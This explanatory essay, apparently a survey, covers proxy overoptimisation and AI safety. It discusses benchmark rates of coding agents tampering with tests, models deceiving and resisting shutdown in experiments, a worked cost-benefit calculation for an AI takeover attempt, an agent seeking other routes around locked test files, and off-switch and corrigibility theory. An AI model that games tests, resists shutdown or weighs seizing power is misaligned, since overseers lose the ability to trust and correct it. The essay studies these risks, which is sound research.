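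A growing gap between visible and hidden test scores doesn't mean the software is getting worse. If an agent's visible score rises from 60 to 100 per cent while its hidden score rises from 40 to 60, the gap doubles even though the software has improved. Zhao and colleagues' results are good evidence that test scores stop being informative, but weaker evidence that optimising for tests eventually lowers quality.

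Other evaluations count how often agents take an illegitimate shortcut, and their rates vary enormously:

- *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports rates between 0 per cent, for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 13.9 per cent, for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.
- *BAITBENCH* (2026), which planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, reports rates between 20.8 per cent, for Kimi K2.5, and 76.1 per cent, for Claude Opus 4.6. Prompting agents to make sure that their results were valid lowered the rate by only about 6 percentage points.

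A given model has no single rate of cheating, because the rate depends on the tasks and can also depend on other agents. Claude Opus 4.6 is the immediate successor of a model that scored zero in the other evaluation. It is much more likely that the two sets of tasks offered very different temptations than that Anthropic's models became far less honest in one version. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) presents evidence from 17 experiments, with about 20,000 agents, that cheating spreads within groups. The agents had explicit instructions not to tamper with tests and could stop and report a faulty one instead.

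The agents are products in public use, but all of these rates come from evaluations, whose designers look for situations where agents are likely to fail. How often the same thing happens in ordinary paid work is unknown. Stronger models also passed more of the hidden tests, so the early gain is real. The later harm depends on how much a developer trusts the visible tests before putting the software to use.

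### Companies that maximise profit

Capitalism, which Tegmark used as a comparison, has a much longer record. In his interview with Wiblin and Harris, he called the tobacco industry a "failure of alignment". Researchers linked smoking to lung cancer in the 1950s, yet governments took decades to require warning labels and restrict advertising to children. Regulation was supposed to restrain the companies, but he said they were rich enough to capture their regulators. He said oil companies did the same by paying to spread doubt about the damage they caused. He concluded that a regulator weaker than what it regulates is in trouble, and that this would also apply to people trying to regulate an AI smarter than they are.

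Profit resembles the proxies in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. It is what customers pay minus what the company spends, so it leaves out smokers' health and a stable climate unless someone puts a price on them.

Oil is a better example of help followed by harm than tobacco. Cheap fuel improved transport, heating and farming for generations before the damage to the climate became serious, whereas cigarettes damaged people's lungs from the start, although this was not known until later. It is widely accepted that burning more oil now does net harm, but not that people are worse off than if nobody had ever drilled for it.

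Companies also work under restraints that a machine with a fixed goal might not have. The law can change what is profitable, by taxing cigarettes or making polluters pay. Such laws often come late, as Tegmark says, but smoking has fallen far in many rich countries since governments acted. A company can fight such a law in court or the legislature, but it usually can't ignore it.

Competition is a less dependable restraint. A restaurant that gives people food poisoning will lose them to the one next door, so competition protects customers who can see what they are getting. It doesn't protect people who aren't part of the sale. A factory that pays to clean up its smoke may lose business to one that doesn't, so competition can add to the optimisation pressure.

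A large company also has many owners, and they want things besides profit. Shareholders breathe polluted air too, and some own shares in the businesses that pollution damages. The company needs thousands of employees to carry out its plans, and any of them can object, resign or talk to a journalist. Most of what the public knows about Facebook's angry emoji came from documents that a former employee, Frances Haugen, gave to the authorities. An AI system that did the work of those employees would remove this check on the company unless someone created another.

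These differences mostly suggest that a capable machine would be harder to correct than a company, which makes the comparison more worrying but also weaker as evidence. The history of tobacco and oil shows that an organisation can pursue a narrow measure for decades despite strong evidence of harm. It can't show what a machine would do, because people with motives of their own made the companies' decisions. This history also isn't fully independent of the evidence about feeds, since platforms rank by engagement largely because it brings in advertising money.

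### Missing comparisons and selective reporting

Very little of this record cleanly compares a system before and after heavy optimisation, because companies change several things at once and keep most of the data private. Independent researchers can randomise what individual users see, but not what everyone else writes. If a ranking system rewards anger, authors may learn to write angrier posts, which will also reach people with chronological feeds. An experiment comparing the two groups would then understate the ranking system's effect. Milli and colleagues raise this problem themselves. It is a reason not to treat the null results as proof of safety, but it isn't evidence of a large hidden effect.

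Reporting is also selective. News outlets cover a chatbot that flatters half a billion people but not a metric that works well for ten years, so these examples can't be used to estimate what share of proxies go wrong. Failures can also be underreported, because journalists notice sudden, embarrassing failures more easily than slow ones, and a company may never look for a harm it doesn't want to find.

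People noticed most of the failures described here and at least partly corrected them. OpenAI began withdrawing its update after four days, while Facebook gave angry reactions extra weight for about three years. In each case the correction depended on information from outside the proxy, such as a survey, a tester's unease or a study of what the promoted posts contained. It also depended on the company being able to change the system. Facebook could change its ranking formula, and OpenAI could replace its chatbot in a day. This record is some reason to expect that people will catch similar mistakes in similar systems. It is much weaker evidence about a system that could hide its failures or prevent people from replacing it, because none of these systems could do either.

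## Whether trained AI systems pursue one fixed goal

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, a robot eventually scores as high on its proxy as the world allows. In the 2026 bound by Marklund and colleagues, an agent finds the best possible plan for a score that nobody revises. Chatbots and coding agents may not work like either.

Whether a trained AI system pursues one fixed goal makes little difference to overoptimisation. Gao and colleagues observed overoptimisation under best-of-*n* sampling, a procedure that has no goals and simply generates a number of answers, such as a hundred, and keeps one. A training algorithm also optimises, whatever kind of system it produces, so users' ratings could push GPT-4o towards flattery without giving it any desire for good ratings.

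The more serious harms depend partly on whether the system itself pursues an outcome. If it does, it has a reason to find another way when people block its first approach, and to stop them from switching it off. A system whose training only gave it habits that scored well has no such reasons, though its habits may still do damage.

### What a reward does to a network

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argues that a system trained on a reward need not want that reward. In the most common kind of reinforcement learning, the training algorithm changes the network after each action according to a rule like this:

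$$\Delta\theta=\eta\,R\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a)$$

Here *θ* is the network's parameters, *π<sub>θ</sub>*(*a*) is the probability that it takes action *a*, *R* is the reward that followed, and *η* is the size of the training step. The rule makes a rewarded action more likely. Suppose a chatbot is equally likely to apologise or argue when a user complains. It apologises and earns a reward of 1. If the network has just one parameter for each action and *η* is 1, the chance of an apology next time rises from 50 to 73 per cent.

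The reward affects only how far the parameters move, and nothing in the update rule gives the network a goal of getting more reward. Turner (2022) writes in *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans* that reward "chisels cognitive circuits into the agent".

The rule doesn't prevent such a desire either. If a network does well in training by working out what its raters like and aiming for that, the rewards will strengthen this habit along with the others. Turner argues that we can't infer a system's goal from its reward, which leaves open what goals, if any, training tends to produce.

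### Two sons

In *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, Turner and Baker (2022) imagine a mother whose son is getting into trouble at school. She can make him care about working hard and behaving well, or about doing whatever she would *rate* as working hard and behaving well. Either way, he does his homework at first.

As the boy who cares about ratings gets cleverer, he learns more about how his mother rates his plans. She has a crush on the gym teacher and, without realising it, gives higher ratings to plans that involve him, so the boy works a little less and spends more time near the gym teacher. Eventually he finds that if he scribbles certain symbols on a blackboard and tilts his head at 63 degrees, her rating will jump to 10 million from the usual 8 or 9.

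The boy who cares about hard work has no use for the scribbles. In Turner's follow-up essay, the boy predicts that his friends' talk about the video game Fortnite will distract him in maths class, so he finds an excuse to leave. He compares plans and chooses one, but he doesn't search for whichever plan would get the highest rating. He can still misjudge plans, but he has no reason to look for ones that would fool him.

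Turner concludes that developers shouldn't build a system whose only aim is a high evaluation, however good the evaluator is. He and Baker expect a superintelligent system to exploit an evaluator even if the task is to move a single strawberry, so they don't blame the problem on the complexity of human values. Turner is about 95 per cent confident that nobody will train an evaluator that is secure against a system as intelligent as the evaluator.

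He therefore shares much of Russell's worry about a machine that searches every possible plan for the highest score. He disagrees that a capable machine has to work that way, and points out that people don't.

The mother in the story can choose which son to have, but a developer can only reward behaviour. The two sons behave alike until one is clever enough to exploit his mother, so a developer may not know which kind of system they have until it is already capable. Turner and Baker also accept that the hard-working son might go wrong in some other way if he became superintelligent.

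### Doubts about predicting AI from first principles

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, objects more broadly that people who predict that AI will inevitably seek power and destroy humanity mistake "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for proof. In his experience, neat stories about AI are often wrong, especially about how a system will behave in situations unlike its training. He thinks these people implicitly assume that a model focuses on one narrow goal, whereas Anthropic's researchers have found models to be psychologically much more complex. He still considers power-seeking a real risk, but for more moderate reasons.

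Amodei knows far more than most people about how current models behave, but he also runs a company that sells them, so he has a financial interest in the answer.

One reply to Amodei, in a discussion of *On The Adolescence of Technology*, is that a system with complicated values could still behave single-mindedly. Suppose a system values parks and computers. With *p* units of resources spent on parks and *c* on computers, its satisfaction is

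$$\big(1-e^{-p}\big)+\Big(1-\frac{1}{1+c}\Big)$$

Both parts level off, but satisfaction with parks does so much sooner. If the system has 10 units to allocate, the best plan puts 61 per cent into computers. That share rises to 98.6 per cent with 1,000 units and 99.997 per cent with a million. An observer would see a system turning nearly everything into computers.

The parks also do very well in the example. They get about 14 of the 1,000 units, which brings satisfaction with them to within about a millionth of its maximum. But if the system places no value on what people wanted to do with the other 986 units, it endangers those plans. The reply therefore shows that having several values isn't enough to make a maximiser safe. However, it assumes that the system maximises something, which is what Amodei and Turner question.

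The same reply describes single-mindedness as a conclusion that people have argued for carefully, not a hidden assumption. It recommends *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, an essay that predicts superintelligence will be ruthless unless someone invents new techniques to prevent it. The essay holds this view despite the evidence from humans and language models. Its author and Amodei could agree about every existing model and still disagree about future ones.

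Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, criticised one common way of making such predictions in an interview by Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020), *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*. Some people argue that because most possible goals would lead a powerful system to do harm, such a system will probably do harm. Garfinkel answered that most possible aeroplanes have at least one window open. If a plane has 100 windows that can each be open or shut, there are about 10<sup>30</sup> arrangements, and only one has them all shut, yet engineers build that one every time. We can't predict what people will build just by counting the possibilities, because we also need to know what their methods tend to produce.

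He added that machine learning often produces subtle behaviour that nobody can specify exactly, such as recognising faces or flying a helicopter, so a machine may be able to learn human preferences even though they are hard to write down. He also said that if AI improves gradually, people will probably see small failures before very large ones. The flattering chatbot and the coding agents that cheated on tests fit that expectation.

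Anyone can see an open window on an aeroplane, but a flaw in a trained network's goal can be hidden. If the goal gives the right behaviour in every test and the wrong behaviour elsewhere, it looks fine until the network meets a situation the tests didn't cover. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI argues, in a passage that Carlsmith quotes, that training corrects a system's false beliefs because they lead to failed predictions, but nothing similar corrects a goal that goes wrong only outside the tested cases. Garfinkel's argument is therefore strongest for situations that developers can test, which may be enough for most ordinary uses of AI.

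### Steady errors and scattered errors

If a system pursues a wrong goal, it should keep making the same kind of mistake. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked for this pattern by splitting models' errors into two parts:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}$$

Bias is how far the average result is from the right one, and variance is how much the results differ from each other. Suppose an office needs 100 chairs. An assistant who orders 110 every time has a squared error of 100, all of it from bias. An assistant who orders 90 half the time and 110 the other half also has a squared error of 100, but all of it comes from variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 for the first assistant and 1 for the second.

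The researchers gave models the same tasks repeatedly, usually at least 30 times each. The models included Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, which were leading systems in 2025, and the open Qwen3 family. The tasks included science questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Longer attempts at the same question were also much less consistent than shorter ones, although about as accurate, so the difficulty of the questions doesn't fully explain the pattern.

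Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained networks to imitate an optimiser moving step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped curve. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that they learned which point to aim for sooner than they learned to move towards it reliably.

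Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. A very bad outcome would then be less likely to result from a plan, but industrial accidents can still kill people.

Variance can make up a larger share of a model's error even when its behaviour becomes less erratic. If a better model cuts squared bias from 100 to 10 and variance from 100 to 40, its total error falls from 200 to 50 and its results are less scattered, but its error-incoherence rises from 50 to 80 per cent.

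Scatter is also easier to remove than bias when people can repeat a task. Averaging 32 independent answers would cut that variance of 40 to 1.25 and leave the squared bias at 10, so variance would make up only 11 per cent of the error. Hägele and colleagues confirmed with o4-mini that averaging reduces variance without affecting bias, but they point out that an agent acting in the world usually can't undo its actions and try again.

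The main limit on this evidence is that the tasks had correct answers. Hägele and colleagues believe that their objectives contained no meaningful mistakes, so the results show how models fail when the goal is right. In the programming tasks, error meant failing the tests, so a program that passed them by a trick would have counted as perfect. The researchers worry that if the training objective is wrong, that mistake would come to account for most of the error, because the other sources of error shrink as models improve.

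### Agents that lose track of their goal

Experiments on long tasks test more directly whether a goal stays fixed. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) describes a stock-trading simulation in which language-model agents had to maximise profits for a fictional hedge fund. Recent agents mostly kept to this goal even under pressure to abandon it. But when they took over from weaker agents that had already drifted from it, and could see what those agents had done, they often drifted too.

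These agents seem to have taken their goal partly from their context, since an agent whose goal was firmly built into its network wouldn't be so easily swayed by a predecessor's record. However, their persistence under direct pressure suggests that models are getting better at keeping a goal once they have it.

*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a different kind of drift, in which a temporary step takes over from the overall task. An agent may keep searching for information it already has. In a team of agents, the one that checks the work may reject answers that are good enough because it gives too much weight to its own job of screening out doubtful answers. The goal these agents pursue is neither fixed in advance nor what the developer asked for. This drift is a version of the confusion between means and ends that kept Marklund and colleagues' simulated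 agent in the middle state for ever.

More reliable agents would waste less time, but they would also pose a greater risk of deception and manipulation. *Inherited Goal Drift* points out that models' inability to pursue a goal steadily over long periods currently reduces this risk. An agent with this limitation would probably forget a deceptive plan as well as its instructions.

### Pressures towards a single goal

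Marklund and colleagues intend their theorem to cover any objective a developer uses, including one that combines hand-written scores, people's choices and a written set of principles (a "constitution"). They treat the combination as a single score.

Having many signals doesn't prevent this. Russell made the same point to Pinker about lists of goals. If a developer scores an answer 8 for helpfulness, 6 for honesty and 9 for safety, with equal weights, the training algorithm uses the average, about 7.7. A less honest answer that was correspondingly more helpful would get the same score. This shows only that *training* optimises a single score. The theorem also requires an agent that works out the best plan for that score, and Turner argues that training may produce something else.

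Longer tasks may bring trained systems closer to pursuing one fixed goal. When an agent works on something for hours, people can't easily judge every step, so developers have good reason to reward the result. Habits such as checking progress and trying another approach when one fails help achieve almost any result, so training will tend to strengthen them. An agent with enough of these habits behaves much as if it wanted the result.

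Customers will also pay for that persistence, because they will want some systems to pursue results over years. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who was about to join Anthropic when he wrote *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, considers this demand the most serious reason to expect AI systems with long-term goals. He also accepts that, other things being equal, an agent that obeys the law will find it harder to make money than one that can break it unnoticed.

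But he thinks the pressure has limits. Companies may want results over several years, but they have no obvious reason to want an agent whose goal covers the whole universe for the rest of time. They want an agent that pursues a result because someone told it to, and another copy of the same model may have quite different instructions. Competition also works against agents that visibly damage the customer's own business, though it protects everyone else less.

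Yudkowsky has championed a more theoretical argument that a sufficiently capable agent will act as if it were maximising one consistent score, because otherwise others could exploit it. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay £1 each time to swap for the fruit it prefers. Three swaps can leave it with the fruit it started with and £3 less.

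Carlsmith doubts that this tells us much about real systems. An agent may refuse to tell a lie today, knowing that refusing will lead it to tell five next week. Its preferences at any one moment need not be circular, even though it isn't minimising lies over time. Even if such an agent sometimes lost something, the loss might be too small to matter. He notes that charisma and energy seem to contribute more to people's success than being impossible to exploit in this way.

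### Must a slightly wrong goal end in disaster?

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect that a future system pursuing a slightly wrong goal of its own would take over the world. Carlsmith, reviewing their argument, agrees that if a system cares about long-term outcomes, has values that aren't exactly right and optimises extremely hard, the result would be worth almost nothing to people. But he doesn't think that developers have to build systems like that, or that every system with some desire for power would try to seize it.

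He says that a system's choice depends on how much it wants the power, how content it is with the best permitted alternative, how much it dislikes the means and how much it fears failure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a successful takeover is worth 10 more to the system than the best permitted option, a failed one is worth 50 less, and the lying and hacking involved subtract 6 either way. If the chance of success is 90 per cent, the attempt is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 − 6, or −2, and the system declines. If the chance is 99 per cent, the attempt is worth 3.4, and the same system, with the same wrong goal, goes ahead.

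Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky and Soares assume that a takeover would be so easy that even a slight desire for power would be enough to motivate it. That may be true of a vastly superior machine, but it is much less plausible for the systems that come before it.

Carlsmith puts more hope in systems that refuse certain actions, as an honest person refuses to lie without working out what the lie would gain. Such a refusal can still work despite mistakes elsewhere in the system's values. A program that sorts photographs of cats can be good enough for everyday use even though someone could design an image to fool it, and Carlsmith thinks a system's refusals might be reliable in the same way. But if the system also pursues some outcome strongly, it may look for a harmful plan that its refusals don't cover, much as the cancer machine moved on to the next plan after each new rule. Carlsmith recognises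 this problem and calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on such refusals in systems smarter than people.

In an earlier essay, from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, Carlsmith asks what the argument would imply about people. The argument is that two sets of values can agree about familiar cases but lead to very different outcomes when someone optimises over a much wider range, and this reasoning applies to people as well as machines. For example, classical utilitarians want to increase happiness and reduce suffering, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. Both would cure a painful disease. With unlimited power, however, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians would empty it of anything that could suffer.

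Yudkowsky's examples raise the same difficulty. He has suggested that the future would lose its value if people stopped getting bored and repeated one perfect experience for ever, or if they lived in a pleasant simulation. Carlsmith has friends who would be happy with such a future, and by Yudkowsky's standard they would be little better than the paperclip maker. Even Yudkowsky would fail a strict enough version of the standard a year later, if a book or a love affair had changed him slightly.

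Carlsmith doesn't claim that this refutes the argument, and he believes that many people would use such power far better than a paperclip maker would. But it creates a problem for anyone who says that values must be exactly right. If the differences between people's values would be disastrous, nobody should have that much power, and a machine that perfectly shared one person's values would be a disaster for everyone else. If those differences would be harmless, being slightly wrong isn't enough for disaster, and the argument needs to say which differences matter.

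The kind of difference probably matters more than its size. Turner compares two people who are fanatical about diamonds, one preferring pink and the other white. He expects a superintelligent version of either to make plenty of diamonds. A machine that aimed for a high *estimate* of the number of diamonds might make none, because it could raise the estimate by fooling whatever produced it. Similarly, in the exponential example of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, giving something half its proper weight caused very little loss, while leaving it out caused unlimited loss.

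### What would favour each side

Repeating a task is an easy way to check whether a system has a wrong goal. If it does, its errors should be in the same direction on each attempt, and this bias should persist as models improve. Errors that vary between attempts suggest accidents. The most useful version of this test would train models of several sizes on a reward with a known flaw, then measure how much of their error came from bias.

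A stronger test is to block a shortcut. Suppose a coding agent has learned to edit the files that test its work. If this is only a habit, locking the files should mostly stop the cheating. If the agent is pursuing a passing result, it will look for another way to get one, perhaps by changing the program that runs the tests. An agent that pursued the same aim across unrelated tasks and after new instructions would be even more worrying, since an instruction alone can make a system pursue a single goal temporarily.

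Models have deceived people and resisted shutdown in experiments, but Carlsmith thinks they mostly did so to be helpful or harmless, to play a role or to finish the task. Some may also have come to value power or survival for its own sake. He hasn't yet seen an especially worrying case of a model going rogue to pursue a strange long-term goal, though he warns that this could change fast.

He also complains that people who worry about AI often count bad behaviour as evidence that AI is hard to make safe, without counting good behaviour as evidence that it is easier. That is fair, but a system with a dangerous goal would also have strong reason to behave well while people were testing it. Good behaviour is therefore better evidence when the system could have gained a great deal by misbehaving and had no sign that anyone was watching.

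## Ways to keep the gains and avoid the harm

The walker reached the village with only a short detour when she took a fresh bearing at every step. Similarly, a designer can replace a proxy objective while the system is running. The designer can also have the system leave unchanged anything the proxy omits, build in uncertainty about what people want, or reduce how hard the system optimises.

### Changing the goal as the work proceeds

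Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell extend their model by letting the human step in at regular intervals. Each time, she looks at what the robot has done, then either gives it a new proxy, keeps the old one or switches the robot off.

That alone guarantees her nothing. Proposition 3 covers the worst robot that still raises its proxy, one that slightly increases an attribute named in the proxy while destroying a huge amount of one the proxy leaves out. However soon she steps in, this robot may already have done more harm than good, so to be safe against it she has to switch it off immediately.

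The human can do better if the robot is efficient, and so does no pointless damage, and if she names the attributes with the highest sensitivities each time she steps in. Theorem 3 then guarantees a region of improvement around the current state. By Proposition 4, her utility is sure to improve if the robot moves too slowly to leave that region before she next steps in.

On the platform whose ad revenue and engagement start at 1 and whose diversity and well-being start at 7, the system travels about 6.4 units before utility peaks at 20, and 12.9 units before users are worse off than at the start. Distance here is measured with the four attributes as coordinates. If the designers review the system every week and it travels one unit a week, they can stop it within a unit of the peak and lose at most 0.1 of utility. If it travels 15 units a week, it has finished by the first review, and utility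 has fallen from 16 to 14.1. The safe speed therefore depends on how fast people react, and a system that works ten times as fast needs reviews ten times as often.

The reviews also have to reveal the harm. The designers left well-being out of the proxy because they couldn't measure it, but under this scheme they have to notice when it has become one of the things users most lack. Noticing this is easier than writing down everything users value, because the designers only have to compare the attributes as they are now. But that comparison doesn't help with harms that appear years later, such as those from Rahwan's IVF advertisements.

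The best experimental support comes from Wolf and colleagues, who found that overoptimisation shrank when they retrained the reward model on fresh comparisons in each round. But their language model had no way to stop the retraining. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that their guarantee fails if the robot hinders the human's attempts to change its proxy. A capable system with a fixed goal may have a reason to resist such changes, because almost any new goal will lead to worse results by the standard of its present one.

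People could begin by rewarding Russell's cancer machine for faster recruitment. Once it had run out of harmless ways to save time, they could switch to an objective that also counted consent. But the machine gives everyone tumours within weeks, so a quarterly review would come too late. People would have to review its plans before it carried them out.

### Leaving everything else alone

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Proposition 2 covers a robot that keeps every attribute left out of the proxy at its starting level. If the proxy also assigns the included attributes the same value the human would when the others stay at those levels, it equals her true utility in every state the robot can reach, so any gain on the proxy is an equal gain in her utility.

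On a platform that starts at (1, 1, 1, 1), with most of its users' attention unused, such a system raises ad revenue and engagement to 7 and stops there. Utility rises from 4 to 16 and never falls. But if the platform starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), all the attention is already in use, and the system can't raise ad revenue or engagement without changing diversity or well-being. Utility stays at 16, although 20 is possible, because the rule forbids good trades as well as bad ones.

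Combining this rule with regular changes of goal removes that cost, at least in the model. In Proposition 5, the human always names the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the robot leaves the others alone. Suppose the platform is at (4, 4, 4, 7.2), where utility is 19.2, and the designers can name only two attributes at a time. The system evens out the first and last attributes, then another unequal pair, and so on:

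| State | Utility |
|---|---|
| (4, 4, 4, 7.2) | 19.2 |
| (5.8, 4, 4, 5.8) | 19.7 |
| (5, 5, 4, 5.8) | 19.8 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 20 |

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this process always approaches the best possible state, but they also say that both of its parts would be hard to build. To leave everything else alone, a system needs information about what that includes, and people can't list it all, as in Russell's example of the colour of the sky.

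Researchers have looked for ways to measure side effects without listing them. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) divides the problem into choosing a baseline and choosing a measure of how far the world has moved from it.

A robot penalised for side effects needs a baseline to compare the world with, and the obvious choices create strange incentives. If a cleaning robot compares the world with how it was at the start, it may stop someone from eating her lunch, because the lunch was there when it arrived. If a medical robot compares the world with what would have happened without it, a cured patient's survival counts as a side effect, and the robot can lower its penalty by letting her die. The paper favours comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. Once the robot has cured the patient, she survives if it does nothing further, so her survival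 is not penalised.

For the measure, a designer can penalise actions that make other states of the world harder to reach, as breaking a vase does for every state with an intact vase. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) describes a more general version, *attainable utility preservation*, which penalises changes in how well the system could achieve a range of other goals. The system then maximises

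$$\text{proxy score}-\lambda\times\text{change in ability to achieve other goals}$$

The hope is that an action with large effects on many unrelated goals probably also affects whatever people forgot to mention. Suppose a quick plan scores 10 and changes the system's ability to achieve those goals by 3, while a careful plan scores 9 and changes nothing. If *λ*, the weight on the penalty for such changes, is 1, the careful plan wins by 9 to 7, but if *λ* is 0.1, the quick plan wins by 9.7 to 9. If *λ* is very large, the system hardly does anything. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes adjusting *λ* while the system runs, and gives guarantees about how often the system will break its limits.

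A penalty of this kind would strongly discourage giving everyone tumours. But curing cancer would also change the world greatly, since millions of people would live longer and whole hospital departments would close. A penalty strong enough to rule out the tumours might rule out the cure too, unless somebody specified which effects were welcome. Specifying them would mean writing part of the list that the penalty was supposed to make unnecessary.

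Specifying the permitted effects is much more practical in an office. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 frontier models on 201 office tasks and used a program to check for changes that the user hadn't authorised. The program found such changes in 15.2 per cent of all runs and in 12.8 per cent of the runs that achieved the user's goal. Someone who checked only whether the work was done would have missed the changes in those successful runs. Ambiguous instructions caused the most trouble, but the rate was still 8.4 per cent on unambiguous tasks that contained traps. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) uses the term "harmful success" for cases where a coding agent finishes a job but does harm in the process, for example by deleting unrelated files or weakening access controls.

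These tests measure the problem but don't try out a penalty. They show that side effects can be defined precisely and checked where a computer records everything that matters. A hospital could use this approach to check whether an agent had altered the wrong patient's file, but not whether it had made patients trust their doctors less.

### Making the system unsure of the goal

Russell's remedy addresses the system's reason to resist a change of goal. According to 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, he proposes three principles: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. Russell attributes the safety of this design to the machine's uncertainty.

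*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows why, using the example of a robot that is designed to do what is best for a person but is uncertain what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to allow or reject it. Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −6 to her, and she knows which.

| Robot's choice | If the action is worth +10 | If it is worth −6 | Average |
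|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −6 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Let her decide | 10 | 0 | 5 |

The robot does best by letting her decide, because she will stop the action only when it is bad. If it disabled its off switch, it would throw away information that it needs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person is rational, waiting beats the best alternative by

$$\Delta=\min\big\{\mathbb E[U\mid U>0]\Pr(U>0),\ \ \mathbb E[-U\mid U<0]\Pr(U<0)\big\}$$

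where *U* is the action's value to her. In the example this is the smaller of 5 and 3. The 3 is the harm she prevents, which is 6 half the time. *Δ* is never negative, and it is above zero whenever the robot thinks the action might be good and might be bad.

The advantage of waiting shrinks as the robot becomes more certain. If it is 99 per cent sure that the action is worth +10, acting at once is worth 9.84 and waiting is worth 9.90, so waiting is better by only 0.06.

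That small margin disappears if the person can make mistakes. Suppose she makes the wrong choice one time in ten. At even odds, waiting is worth 4.2, much better than the 2 from going ahead without her. At 99 per cent, waiting is worth only 8.9, so the robot goes ahead. In this example it stops deferring once it is more than about 84 per cent sure.

People would sometimes want a system to ignore a shutdown command. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. The danger is a system that is confident and wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that errors in what programmers tell a system about possible human preferences can remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command. For example, suppose an action could be worth either −6 or +10 to a person. If the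 programmers leave out −6, the robot is certain that the action is worth +10, so when she reaches for the switch, it concludes that she is making a mistake.

Designers could make the system more uncertain than the evidence justifies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this makes it defer more but do less good, and that the loss grows with the number of available actions. Carey suggests making obedience to shutdown commands depend on fewer assumptions, such as the correctness of one small module that engineers can verify. Such a module would still work if the system's beliefs about people were wrong, though Carey also describes problems with simple ways of building one.

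The game also assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In one example, an assistant has some code for deleting files. The user knows which version of the operating system she has, and only the assistant knows which version the code suits. The payoffs are:

| | Old code | New code |
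|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

All four cases are equally likely. If the assistant always waits, the user's best rule is to allow the code only on the new system, which is worth 1 on average. The two do better if the assistant runs old code without asking and waits only when the code is new, which is worth 1.75. Even though the assistant's goal is identical to the user's and she makes no mistakes, under the best policy the assistant sometimes acts without asking her.

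If an AI assistant could share all its information with a person, it could always leave the decision to her. But Garber and colleagues prove that giving her only some of the information she lacks can make it optimal for the assistant to defer less. This matters for an assistant that draws on all the biomedical literature, because no doctor could take in that much information.

Learning preferences from behaviour is also difficult, as Russell acknowledges. A machine that assumed people were perfectly rational might conclude that someone who lost a chess game by mistake had wanted to lose. People also disagree, and their preferences change, so a machine might learn to shape those preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy. The results Russell cites in favour of his design are theorems about simplified games, and they don't show how well a real system would handle these problems.

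A machine built on his principles would treat "cure cancer" as partial evidence of what people want. It would presumably infer that they also want to be free of tumours, and ask before trying anything doubtful. It might still go wrong if it became convinced that patients who refused to join trials didn't understand their own interests.

### Deference as the only goal

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, thinks developers should not try to teach a system human values, at least at first. In an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in 2025, he proposed training it only for *corrigibility*. A corrigible system keeps the people in charge informed and able to correct it or shut it down, even when it is much more capable than they are. The enchanted brooms in Disney's *Fantasia* lack this property, because they keep fetching water while Mickey Mouse begs them to stop.

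Researchers at MIRI had earlier tried to take a system that already had a goal and add a willingness to shut down. Harms thinks they failed because the original goal gave the system a reason to stay on, a conflict that doesn't arise if deference is the only goal.

Harms also argues that developers could recover from getting corrigibility slightly wrong. A system with slightly wrong values would tend to protect them from change, whereas a mostly corrigible one would tend to point out its own flaws. His example is a system whose goals are weighted 99 per cent towards corrigibility and 1 per cent towards making paperclips. Escaping would help it make paperclips but make it less corrigible. With enough paperclips, the gain could still outweigh the loss, so Harms wants people to find and fix the remaining flaws while the system is too weak to gain that much by escaping. He calls the plan extremely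 dangerous and would prefer that nobody built such a system yet.

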